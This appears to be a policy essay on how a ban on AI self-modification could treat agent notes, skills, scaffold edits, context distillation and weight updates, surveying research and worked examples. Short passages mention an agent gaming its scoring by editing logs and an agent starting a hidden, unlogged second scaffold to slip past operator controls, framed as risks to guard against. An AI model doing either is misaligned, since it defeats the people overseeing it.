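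Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, classify self-improvement by what a system can change: its weights, training data, objective, architecture or code. Their lowest category is ordinary training, which few people would want to ban as self-improvement. Their highest, which they call "currently theoretical", is recursive self-improvement, in which a system can change all five and designs ever more capable versions of itself.

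The Darwin Gödel Machine fits awkwardly between the two. The closest category is a system that changes its own algorithm or architecture, but every technical category in the scheme includes changes to the weights. The scheme has no clear place for an agent that rewrites everything except its weights, or for one that only keeps notes.

Definitions like Anthropic's are useful for forecasting when AI development might no longer require people. They are a poor trigger for a ban meant to take effect early, because the ban would allow every partial step and apply only once an AI system could do all of AI development without people.

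### Where a skill becomes part of the scaffold

A law that allowed agents to save skills but not to rewrite their scaffolds would have to tell the two apart. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) distinguishes systems by whether they rewrite their own "improvement machinery". Voyager, a Minecraft agent, adds skills to its library but doesn't change the software that it uses to add them. Hyperagents can rewrite the equivalent software.

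A file's form doesn't reliably show whether an agent has rewritten its software or saved a skill. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each tool is a separate program with a description that the model reads, much like a skill. If an agent adds a tool for searching code and the model is free to ignore it, the agent has in effect saved a skill. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools in this way while running.

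The rule that makes an agent retry after an empty fix is different, because it runs after every attempt whether or not the model calls it. One workable test is to count a change as a skill if it takes effect only when the model selects it for a task, and as a scaffold edit otherwise. The invoice script in version (b) is a skill by this test, but it becomes a scaffold edit if the agent sets it to run at the start of every session. Replacing the agent's only editor is also a scaffold edit, because the model can no longer choose the old one.

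This test misses some changes that matter. In *Skill∞*, the model selects and reads its instructions for revising skills like any other skill, but those instructions affect every skill the agent revises afterwards. The law would therefore need a second test for whether a change affects how the agent finds, writes, checks or keeps later changes, or what it is permitted to do. A change that meets either test would count as rewriting the scaffold.

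An operator could enforce much of this with ordinary file permissions. The agent could write to its skill folder but only read the code for searching, saving, testing and logging. The logging code should be read-only because, in the cheating case, hiding the scoring function did little good while the agent could edit the log the function relied on. Some designs deliberately leave part of the checking open to change. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reports that in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a reviewer that gives early feedback evolves along with the coding agent, although the full benchmark test still follows.

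Even with file permissions in place, an agent that can run commands could write a second scaffold inside its skill folder and start it from there, with its own search code and no logging. The operator could leave that scaffold without a model to run by giving the password for calling the model only to the protected scaffold and blocking the agent's programs from reaching any other model.

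## Whether context, retrieval and weight changes can do the same work

Banning only weight changes makes sense if they can do something that a note can't. Several mathematical results seem to suggest they can't, and one of them converts any context into a weight change that produces exactly the same output. If notes and weight changes are equivalent, exempting notes looks arbitrary. But they could be equivalent in at least three senses, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

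### Same output, same behaviour, same reach

Let F(θ, C, x) be the output of a model with weights θ when it receives context C and input x, and let ∅ be an empty context. For the invoice agent, C might be the note about the "Release" button and x might be a picture of the portal. Someone who calls notes and weight changes equivalent could mean any of the following.

- Same output: for this C and this x, some weights θ′ give F(θ′, ∅, x) = F(θ, C, x).
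- Same behaviour: a single θ′ gives F(θ′, ∅, x) ≈ F(θ, C, x) for every x in a class of tasks, such as all the pages of the portal.
- Same reach: whatever a model could learn through changes to its weights, it could also do with its present weights and a suitable context.

"Same output" allows the weights to differ for every page the agent sees, while "same behaviour" requires one set of weights that works for all pages, which is what training produces. "Same reach" matters most for a ban because, if it holds, an agent with frozen weights could become at least as capable as one that retrains itself.

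### A training step inside the model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that alternate two types of layer. An attention layer compares the current piece of text with earlier pieces and gathers information from those that match. The next layer multiplies the result by matrices of weights.

Attention can imitate training in a simple case, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed. The task is to predict y from x with a rule of the form y = Wx, given N examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves W a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For squared error, one step is

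ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢᵀ

where η sets the size of the step. If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new x after this step is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A simple attention layer can compute the same sum. It takes the dot product xᵢ · x of each example in its context with the new input, then adds up the examples' answers yᵢ, weighted by those products.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.4, training moves W from 0 to 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. The attention layer computes 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6), which is also 6, without changing its own weights.

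The researchers also trained small attention layers on many such tasks, and the trained weights matched their construction, so a model can acquire this mechanism without anyone designing it in. But the proof uses linear attention, which omits softmax, the step that turns the match scores into shares adding up to 1. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that practical transformers include softmax, and that such analyses also assume linear regression and a special input format. Von Oswald and his colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how models learn from context.

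### A context rewritten as a weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that doesn't depend on the type of attention. Let A(C, x) be the list of numbers that the attention layer passes on for input x when the context is C, and A(x) the list it passes on without the context. The next layer multiplies this list by a weight matrix W. The researchers looked for a change ΔW that makes up for the missing context:

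(W + ΔW)·A(x) = W·A(C, x)

The smallest such change is

ΔW = (W·ΔA)·A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|², where ΔA = A(C, x) − A(x)

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1). Then:

- ΔA = (0, 1), and W·ΔA = (1, 1).
- |A(x)|² = 1, so ΔW has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0).
- With the context and the old weights, the output is W·(1, 1) = (3, 1).
- Without the context, W + ΔW has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, 0) also gives (3, 1).

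The two outputs match exactly, which proves "same output" for this layer. Dherin and colleagues extend the proof to whole stacks of layers.

However, the formula for ΔW contains A(x), so the change depends on the input. Suppose another input has A(x₂) = (0, 1), and the context moves it to (1, 1) as well. The right output is again (3, 1). But the ΔW above turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), so the model outputs W·(0, 1) = (1, 1), the same as without the note. This input needs a ΔW with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) instead.

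Adding the two changes together happens to work for both inputs because a matrix this small can meet two such requirements, but it usually can't meet a third. For example, if A(x₃) = (1, 1) and the context moves it to (1, 2), the right output is (4, 2), but the combined change produces (6, 2). Real models have far larger matrices, but they also have to handle far more inputs.

For this reason, Dherin and colleagues conclude that a transformer's context generally has no exact equivalent in one fixed weight change. They did find an approximate one. Using up to 100 sample inputs, they computed the single change that came closest to all the individual ones. In a small model trained on linear regression, this "thought patch" came close to the effect of the context even on new inputs, provided that the sample was large enough. This supports "same behaviour", but only approximately and for a very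 narrow class of tasks. (Context distillation, which trains a model to absorb a context permanently, pursues the same goal in full-sized models.)

The researchers also describe each new piece of context as a step of gradient descent. This description is less significant than it sounds because, as they point out, any series of changes added to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on some suitably chosen error.

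*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the designs that current models use and tested it on Google's Gemma 3 and on Falcon, another open model. In one test, the prompt asked for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. The researchers removed the prompt, changed the weights to compensate and compared the outputs. At high numerical precision, the altered Gemma model chose the same token as the original every time. In a less precise number format, it agreed 87.5% of the time, and a more careful calculation raised this to 100%.

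But the researchers had to compute new weights for every token, which required first running the original model with the full prompt and recording each layer's output. Their method therefore can't replace a note, because it needs the note to compute the weights. They present it as a way to describe the effect of context, and add that the proof doesn't mean a transformer carries out such a learning procedure.

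### Looking up text instead of training on it

Retrieval can also stand in for training more directly. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a language model that looks up similar passages before it predicts each word. They ran a trained model once over a large collection of text. At every position, they stored the model's numerical summary of the preceding words, together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, the system finds the stored summaries closest to the current one and lets each vote for the word that followed it, with closer matches counting for more. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

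p = λ·p(neighbours) + (1 − λ)·p(model)

If the model gives the right word a 10% chance, the neighbours give it 80% and λ is 0.25, the combined chance is 27.5%. This method changes the model's final probabilities, whereas the invoice agent's search adds a note to the context.

The numbers below are perplexity measurements on text from Wikipedia. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

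| Training text | Text available for lookup | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | None | 19.59 |
| 3 billion tokens | None | 15.17 |
| 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 13.73 |

Retrieving from the larger collection worked better than training on it. A limit on training compute would have treated the best and worst of these three systems the same, since both contain the same trained model.

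Lookup was less effective when the subject changed. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on a collection of books. Letting it look up text in other books lowered this to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89.

Better word prediction also doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added the same kind of lookup to three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The lookup helped a little with pattern-recognition tasks, such as telling whether a review is positive. It generally didn't help with reasoning and often made it worse. One model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1% when it used a store of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews.

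The researchers then made sure that the right answer was always among the retrieved neighbours. Accuracy on questions that require combining facts from two articles rose from 25.1% to 49.9%. The system still got half of these questions wrong, even though its perplexity on them had fallen from 158 to 8, which would normally indicate a far better model. Perplexity alone would therefore have made lookup seem a better substitute for training than it was.

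This is weaker evidence about current agents because they usually put whole passages into the context, where the model can reason about them before answering.

### Learning the same facts by reading and by training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. They used invented people and nonsense words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", so that the model couldn't already know the answers.

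In one test, the model had to name a person from a description, using facts of the form "this person directed that film". It answered almost perfectly when the facts were in its context, but got almost everything wrong after fine-tuning on them, because it tended to answer with names that had come last in its training sentences. If the invoice agent's model had trained on "Acme uses Portal B", it might be unable to say which customer uses Portal B, though it could answer easily with that sentence in its context.

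The gap was smaller in other tests. The researchers also had the model read the facts, write out what followed from them and then train on these inferences as well. Fine-tuning then did about as well as context, and sometimes better. So the two routes can produce similar behaviour, but a developer may have to do extra work to make them match.

*Latent learning* (2025), by Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, explains the problem by comparing it to experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze. The rats ignored the food and water, but went straight to them later when they needed them. Training mostly prepares a model for its current task, and can miss information that would matter for a different one. A stored record keeps the whole experience, so nobody has to predict which parts will be useful.

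The researchers tested models with a perfect search that always supplied a relevant record. This overcame many of the failures, though real searches do worse. To learn to use such records, the models also had to be trained on examples whose answers depended on information elsewhere in the same example. An agent's ability to benefit from notes therefore depends partly on its weights.

Training has the advantage when the task is to learn a pattern from many examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages made of symbols arranged by fixed rules. They tested whether each model assigned higher probability to correct strings than to strings with one error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512. With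 up to 32 examples in context, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

The numbers of examples differ because some models could not fit more than 32 into their context. Most models still did better with fine-tuning when both methods used the same number of examples. Neither method did better than the other on languages with altered rules, where both worked only if the new language was very close to the old one.

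Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether a model rated the same strings as likely or unlikely under both routes. The ratings agreed fairly well when the model had learned only part of the language, and less as it learned more. If this holds more widely, two agents that reached the same high score by different routes could fail on different inputs, so a safety test of one would provide little evidence about the other.

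### When the world changes

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model over a series of stages, mostly using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two change only text. GEPA rewrites the model's standing instructions, and ACE keeps the kind of playbook described in *Agentic Context Engineering*. Others change the weights, including a form of self-distillation that trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to its earlier ones.

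The model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, and then biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after it adapted the instructions to biology. Self-distillation was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above where they started.

The results were different when facts changed. The researchers tested the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and on facts that hadn't. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1. With self-distillation, that score fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15, so here the weight changes damaged more of what the model already knew.

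In a test with a copy of Gmail, agents had to complete chains of actions, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, a playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and training on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised a smaller model's rate from zero to 40%.

The researchers conclude that text alone is not enough in most of these situations. Their evidence supports this for GEPA and ACE, but not for memory in general. Both methods used a single document for every task, so advice about biology could displace advice about finance. An agent that stores separate notes and searches for the right one has less need to overwrite anything. The tests also used small models with reasoning mode switched off.

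### The limits of text on a fixed model

In theory, a transformer with fixed weights can compute every function a computer can, if it receives the right prompt. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed such a transformer in *Ask, and it shall be given*. The prompt contains a program in a very simple language, with instructions such as "move left" and "write 1", and the transformer carries it out, writing down each step as it goes. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that a suitably built transformer can also imitate another neural network whose weights are given in the prompt.

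Both proofs rely on a transformer chosen to suit the purpose, so they show that "same reach" is possible for some models, but not that it holds for a model trained on ordinary text. Qiu and colleagues also assume exact arithmetic and let the model write as many intermediate steps as it needs.

Other proofs show that prompting can fail. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a set of two examples that no prompt of any length can teach to a single-layer transformer. The examples share a token but need different outputs for it.

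In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers just by switching ordinary text prompts, which they call hard prompts. This holds even if the prompts may be much longer than the answers. The result is compatible with that of Qiu and colleagues, because here the model must produce the answers directly, without writing out its working first.

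A prompt much shorter than the task is unlikely to help a model do a task it can't already do. For example, a list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, but a fixed model prompted with a 20-bit note can produce at most about a million of them, because there are only about a million such notes. With a prompt much longer than the task, the question tends to have too little influence on the output, so the model gives the same answer to every question of the same length. Prompts roughly as long as the answers avoid both problems.

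These are worst-case results, and real work is far more regular than an arbitrary list of answers, so a short note such as "Press Release after reloading" covers thousands of invoices. The proofs also use the same prompt for every question, while an agent with a memory store can retrieve a different note for each one.

Even if a good note exists, the agent still has to find it. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best weights either, but researchers understand it much better. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that agents usually improve their memory by having a language model revise its own notes. There is little theory on when this helps, whether the revisions converge, or how to tell a better note from a reworded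 one.

### Search, length and cost

Many agents search their memory by comparing lists of numbers, as the router in Memento-Skills does. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the length of these lists limits which combinations of documents a search can return. If the invoice agent needs both its note on the portal and its note on Danish sales tax, there may be no query that returns exactly that pair. The best search models available at the time failed a test built around this limit, even though the test's questions were very simple.

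*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when they could find all the relevant information. A similar drop occurred when the relevant facts came right before the question. Having the model repeat the facts before solving the problem helped. Knowledge in the weights avoids this drop because it takes up no space in the context.

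The two routes also fail differently when they run out of room. In an overfull memory store, notes crowd the search results or the system deletes some, but the remaining notes stay intact. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), training a model on too much new material overwrites older content directly, which is harder to undo.

Training and notes also differ in when the firm pays for them. Training is expensive at the start, but using what the model learned costs nothing extra. A note is cheap to write, but the firm pays for the agent to read it each time. If the agent reads 500 tokens of notes for each of 2,000 invoices a day, it processes a million extra tokens daily. A company with a very large number of users therefore has a financial reason to move common lessons into the weights, even if notes would work equally well.

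### From the same effect to the same rule

Someone who wants a ban to cover notes could argue from the equivalence results that every note has the same effect as some change to the weights. They could add that a rule should treat acts with the same effect alike, so a self-modification ban that covers an agent changing its own weights should also cover an agent writing itself a note.

The argument also works in reverse. If lawmakers exempted notes, a company could claim the same exemption for an agent that retrains itself every night to reproduce the effect of its notes. Lawmakers therefore can't decide from equivalence alone whether to ban both or allow both.

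The claim about notes is also fully true only for one output at a time, and in that form it covers far too much. The formula of Dherin and colleagues holds for any context and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model. A customer's email or a picture of the portal therefore has the same effect as some weight change. If this were enough to make writing a note self-modification, reading an email would be self-modification too. A supporter of the argument could reply that only lasting text that the agent wrote for itself should count. That rule is reasonable, but it depends on who wrote the text and how long it lasts, and the formula has no bearing on either.

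Having the same effect is also probably not enough reason to apply the same rule. A note and a weight change that produce the same output today can still differ in at least three ways that matter to a regulator.

One difference is how far the effect spreads. A note changes the agent's behaviour only when it is in context, while training changes weights that the model may use for any input. In the Wikipedia test, self-distillation halved the score on facts that should have stayed the same. GEPA also lost some of these facts, because its text was part of the instructions for every question. A note that the scaffold always loads can therefore affect behaviour nearly as widely as training.

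Notes are also easier to undo than weight edits. An operator who removes a note gets back exactly the model that the developer tested. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a weight edit leaves no record of which fact it replaced or how to restore it. A developer who kept the old weights can return to them, however. But a note that a company loads for every customer could outlast several versions of the model.

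The effect of a note is easier to check than the effect of a training example, even before anyone reads the note. An operator can have the agent process the same invoice with and without the note and compare the results. Doing the same for a training example means training the model again without it. Testing notes gets harder as the store grows, because removing one may change nothing if another contains the same advice.

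The argument for treating context and weight changes alike is much stronger for rules about what an agent can do, such as the British draft bill's rules on cyberattack, which apply however the agent's skill improved. For rules on approval, record-keeping and reversal, the differences between the two kinds of change are good reasons to treat them differently. The equivalence results make Premise 1, that the model is unchanged, less reassuring, because a context can change the output exactly as new weights would.

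Some forms of memory don't fit either category. A soft prompt is a list of numbers that a developer trains and inserts into the model's input in place of words, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Yu and colleagues note that earlier work proved soft prompts can make a model memorise any finite set of data, which ordinary text can't always do. Cartridges, another of the eight methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, trains a small component for each new stage and attaches it to a frozen model.

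An operator can delete a soft prompt as easily as a note, but a soft prompt consists of trained numbers that nobody can read as text. If a law exempted everything outside the model, an agent could legally train a new soft prompt every night. Drafters could prevent this by defining weights to include any trained numbers, wherever the agent stores them.

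## Moving memories into model weights

A developer can move a note from a memory store into a model's weights by training the model until it behaves as if the note were in its context, then deleting the note. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, call this memory consolidation, after the process that settles new experiences into long-term memory in the human brain. A law that exempted notes but restricted weight changes would have to address this step, because it turns an exempt note into a restricted weight change.

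### One round of training

The usual method is context distillation. A developer takes two copies of the same model. The "teacher" has weights θ and receives the context C. The "student" has weights φ, which start out equal to θ, and never sees C. Training changes φ to minimise

average over x of KL( p_θ(· | C, x) ‖ p_φ(· | x) )

where x is the input. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. For each possible next word, it takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. It then averages these logarithms, giving more weight to the words that the teacher finds likely. The result is zero only if the two copies agree completely.

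Suppose the model can either reload the page or stop. In this example, with invented numbers, the teacher has the note about the "Release" button and reloads 95% of the time, while the student lacks the note and reloads 5% of the time. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65. If training raises the student's reload rate to 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

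A full round for the invoice agent could go like this:

1. The developer takes the note from the memory store as C.
2. A model invents situations where the note might matter, such as a green tick after "Submit", or a clerk asking whether an invoice has gone out.
3. The teacher responds to each situation with the note in its context, and the developer records its probabilities for each word.
4. The student gets the same situations without the note, and training adjusts φ until its probabilities match.
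5. The developer tests the student on new situations and deletes the note if it passes.

If the situations all come from this one portal, the student may start reloading every page that has a "Submit" button. To limit such side effects, Cortex mixes in ordinary questions together with the model's own earlier answers.

The method predates today's agents. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used it on a long prompt that made a model more helpful, honest and harmless. They ran a model with 52 billion weights on text that followed the prompt and saved the 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then trained models of several sizes to match those probabilities without the prompt. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, had a teacher model work through a problem step by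 step and trained a student model to give only the final answer. Distillation can therefore put the result of some reasoning, as well as facts and instructions, into the weights.

### Small add-ons in place of a document

A developer can also train a small component to attach to the model, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. When a transformer processes a text, it computes two lists of numbers for each token in each attention layer. Servers keep these lists in a cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the text before every new word. The cache can be very large. One model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens.

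*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaced this cache with a much smaller, trained one. The model generated and answered questions about pieces of a document, and context distillation then adjusted the numbers in the small cache until the model answered as if it had the document. Averaged over the tests, the model did as well with these "cartridges" as with the full document, while using 38.6 times less memory. Training one for a model with 8 billion weights took about 30 minutes on eight powerful chips. The generated questions and answers were essential, because a cartridge trained on the raw text instead could recite it almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of question.

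Another common add-on is an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 64,000.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network that reads a document and outputs an adapter for it in less than a second. On a reading test, a small model with such an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. On a test with longer documents, it reached about 86%. Ordinary context distillation reached about 75% and took nearly eight minutes per document.

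Doc-to-LoRA is fast, but *Doc-to-Atom* (2026) reports that it recalls long documents less well and that its adapters interfere with unrelated questions. In the Cortex tests, Doc-to-LoRA recovered 95% of the benefit of having the information in context when it absorbed a single new fact, but only 24% when it absorbed 50 facts at once.

Researchers have since applied the idea to much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a network that writes adapters for a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter and no text in its context, the model predicted 84.9% of the next tokens in documents new to the network, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This measures how well the model can continue a document, which is easier than using the information in it.

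### Training on an agent's own work

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a full method for moving an agent's experience into its weights. The agents played two simple puzzle games without knowing the rules. After a batch of games, the model wrote down lessons from its own records, and context distillation trained those lessons into the weights. The new model then played more games and wrote more lessons. The table gives the share of games won after one round.

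| Game and model | Experience used | In context | Trained into weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B (7.5% without experience) | Raw records of games | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Written lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B (7.3% without experience) | Lessons from a larger model | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | The model's own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |

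The lessons worked better in the weights than in the context, possibly because training covered many game positions beyond those that produced the lessons. Gains levelled off as lessons piled up in the context, but after each round of training the model could start a new list from a higher score. The experiments used small models and toy games, so they are weak evidence of how much a large model would gain.

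An older approach saves an agent's successful runs and trains the model to reproduce them. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a model learned less about programming, and forgot more, when trained on successful answers from a teacher with extra information than when trained on its own attempts.

When a model practises on its own attempts, the teacher also can't reinforce correct steps that never appear in them. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) picked mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. Training on the model's own attempts barely helped, while training on the teacher's full solutions helped much more. As a compromise, they have the teacher rewrite only the part where the model went wrong. For the invoice agent, that would be the moment when it sees a green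 tick and stops.

A developer can also train a model to use a skill library. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called SAGE, which gives an agent pairs of similar tasks in simulated apps. The agent starts each pair with an empty library and can reuse any skill it saves during the first task on the second. It earns one point for each task it completes. If it completes the second task using a skill from the first, it earns an extra point for the second task, and an extra point for the first if that also succeeded. The training therefore rewards the agent for writing skills that turn out to be useful.

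| Qwen2.5-32B | Tasks completed | Sets of three similar tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a library, before training | 30.7% | 19.6% | 13.4 |
| With a library, after SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| Empty library, after SAGE | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without a library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 |

Emptying SAGE's skill library removed only 0.6 points of a 41-point gain in tasks completed, though the score fell more on sets of similar tasks. Most of the gain probably didn't come from stored skills, because SAGE begins by training the model on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that alone raised the score to 55.2%. Even so, a regulator who ordered the operator to delete the library would remove very little of what the agent had learned.

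### What training loses

Zhang, He and colleagues measure consolidation with two numbers. The consolidation rate is the share of a context's benefit that remains after the context is removed. If a model scores 40% without a note, 80% with it and 75% after training on it, the rate is 35/40, or 87.5%. The retention rate is the share of the model's original performance on everything else that remains after training.

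At its best, their method reached a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8% when they trained 50 new facts, one after another, into a model with 14 billion weights. The strongest older method they tested reached a consolidation rate of 28.5%.

The method had more problems on other tasks. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to refuse questions about certain subjects, but its answers about neighbouring subjects got worse. On simulated household tasks, two versions of the method recovered nearly all the benefit of the agent's experience. One kept 95% of the model's other abilities but the other kept only 23%, so success on the trained task can hide serious damage. On customer-service tasks, training with one version lowered the model's success rate from 60.3% to 56.3%.

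Training also discards details that a note can include, such as who wrote it, when, and for which website. If the portal's owner fixes the "Submit" button, the firm can delete the note about it, but a learned habit of reloading the page will remain in the weights until someone trains it away.

*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when an agent can safely stop using its old records. The researchers trained a model on material that included a stronger model's demonstrations, then tested it on questions that require facts from several articles. With all 600 records available, the model scored 71.1 out of 100. Removing nearly all of them straight after training lowered the score to 66.8. When the researchers first checked which skills the model had learned and removed only the records for those skills, it scored 70.9 with 269 records left. Removing the same number at random gave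 67.6.

They warn that deleting a record from the store does not erase what the weights have absorbed from it, including errors and private information. A user who deletes a memory may therefore leave some of its content in the model.

### Memory or weights?

Some of these components are hard to classify. The table sorts them by the origin of their numbers.

| Stored item | Where its numbers come from | Best treated as |
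|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cache of a note | The frozen model computes them as it reads the note | Memory, if the operator keeps the note |
| Cartridge | Training | Weights |
| Trained adapter | Training | Weights |
| Doc-to-LoRA adapter | A trained network computes them from a document | Weights, but close to the line |
| Trained retriever | Training on searches | Weights of a second model |

An ordinary cache stores the note in another format. Nobody can read it directly, but an inspector can run the model on the note again and check that the numbers match. A cartridge would fail this check, even though it is the same kind of file and goes in the same place. Eyuboglu and colleagues start each cartridge as an ordinary cache of the document's opening and then train it, so it stops being an ordinary cache at the first training step. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) states that all the model's parameters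 stay frozen during this training, so cartridges create the same loophole as soft prompts.

A company can detach an adapter and get back the model it tested, so it might argue that the adapter is memory. But if the company merges the adapter into the model, as Cortex does with its updates, there is nothing left to detach. A regulator could reasonably set lighter rules for adapters that stay separate without classing them as notes.

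Defining weights as any trained numbers would leave out Doc-to-LoRA's adapters. A network computes each adapter from a document, much as a model computes a cache, so nobody trains the adapter itself. However, the adapter changes the model's weight matrices, and an operator could merge it into them and discard the document. The definition should therefore also cover stored numbers that alter a model's weight matrices when loaded, which would include Doc-to-LoRA's adapters but not ordinary caches.

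Trained retrievers, such as the router in Memento-Skills, count as weights too. When Yang and colleagues compare methods, they don't count training a retriever as updating the model that acts. That convention suits research but would leave a loophole in a law.

### The laundering argument

Suppose a law forbids agents to change their own weights but exempts everything in a memory store. The invoice agent and thousands like it fill their stores for a year. The developer then trains its next model on the contents and gives that model to the same customers with empty stores. No agent changed its own weights, but the new model's weights contain what the agents taught themselves that year. On this argument, the exemption lets the developer move the agents' learning into weights legally, and the ban only delays this.

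The experiments support much of this. Dong and colleagues showed that an agent's lessons can work better as training material than as notes. Training on raw records raised the Sokoban score by only 0.3 points, while training on written lessons raised it by 13.9. Writing lessons from the records, which a memory exemption would allow, therefore made the records worth training on. In all six of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, the trained model without its memory beat the untrained model with it.

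The argument is less convincing as a reason to ban memory. In the design by Dong and colleagues, the developer's servers write the lessons from records of finished sessions, so the agent itself needs no memory store. A company barred from giving its agents memory could still keep their logs, extract the lessons later and train on them. A ban on memory would make the agents less useful in the meantime without preventing this.

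Companies already train models on records of how people use their products. Cursor, which makes a coding agent called Composer, trains it on users' interactions with it. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a system that produces a new version of the model's weights every five hours.

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on data from individual accounts that use its coding assistant, Copilot, unless the user opts out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The policy excludes business accounts. GitHub says it doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories, but the training data can include prompts and code snippets from someone working in one. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, the data also includes Copilot's outputs, file names and user feedback. In internal tests,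 training on data from Microsoft employees led users to accept more of Copilot's suggestions.

Neither company's announcement specifically mentions memory stores. But notes an agent retrieves become part of the prompt, so a policy that allows training on prompts would presumably allow training on those notes too.

### Applying the ban at the training step

A supporter of the exemption can reply that laundering still requires someone to train a model, and the law can regulate that step. Agents could keep their notes, but a developer would need approval and new safety tests before training on them. This answers the argument in principle, but it works in practice only if the regulator knows when training happens and where the data came from.

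Most of this training uses too little computing power for compute limits to reveal it. Eight current chips running at full speed for 30 minutes, roughly what a cartridge needs, perform about 10¹⁹ operations, around a millionth of the 10²⁵ threshold reported for the Sanders-Casar bill. Doc-to-LoRA needs no new training once its network exists, so the rule would have to cover any process that writes new weights, whatever its size.

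Developers can trace the data within a single system. In ENGRAM, each record includes the task, the agent's actions, the outcome and the source, and labels distinguish the agent's own runs from a teacher's demonstrations. With records like these, a developer could show an inspector which of an agent's experiences went into an update.

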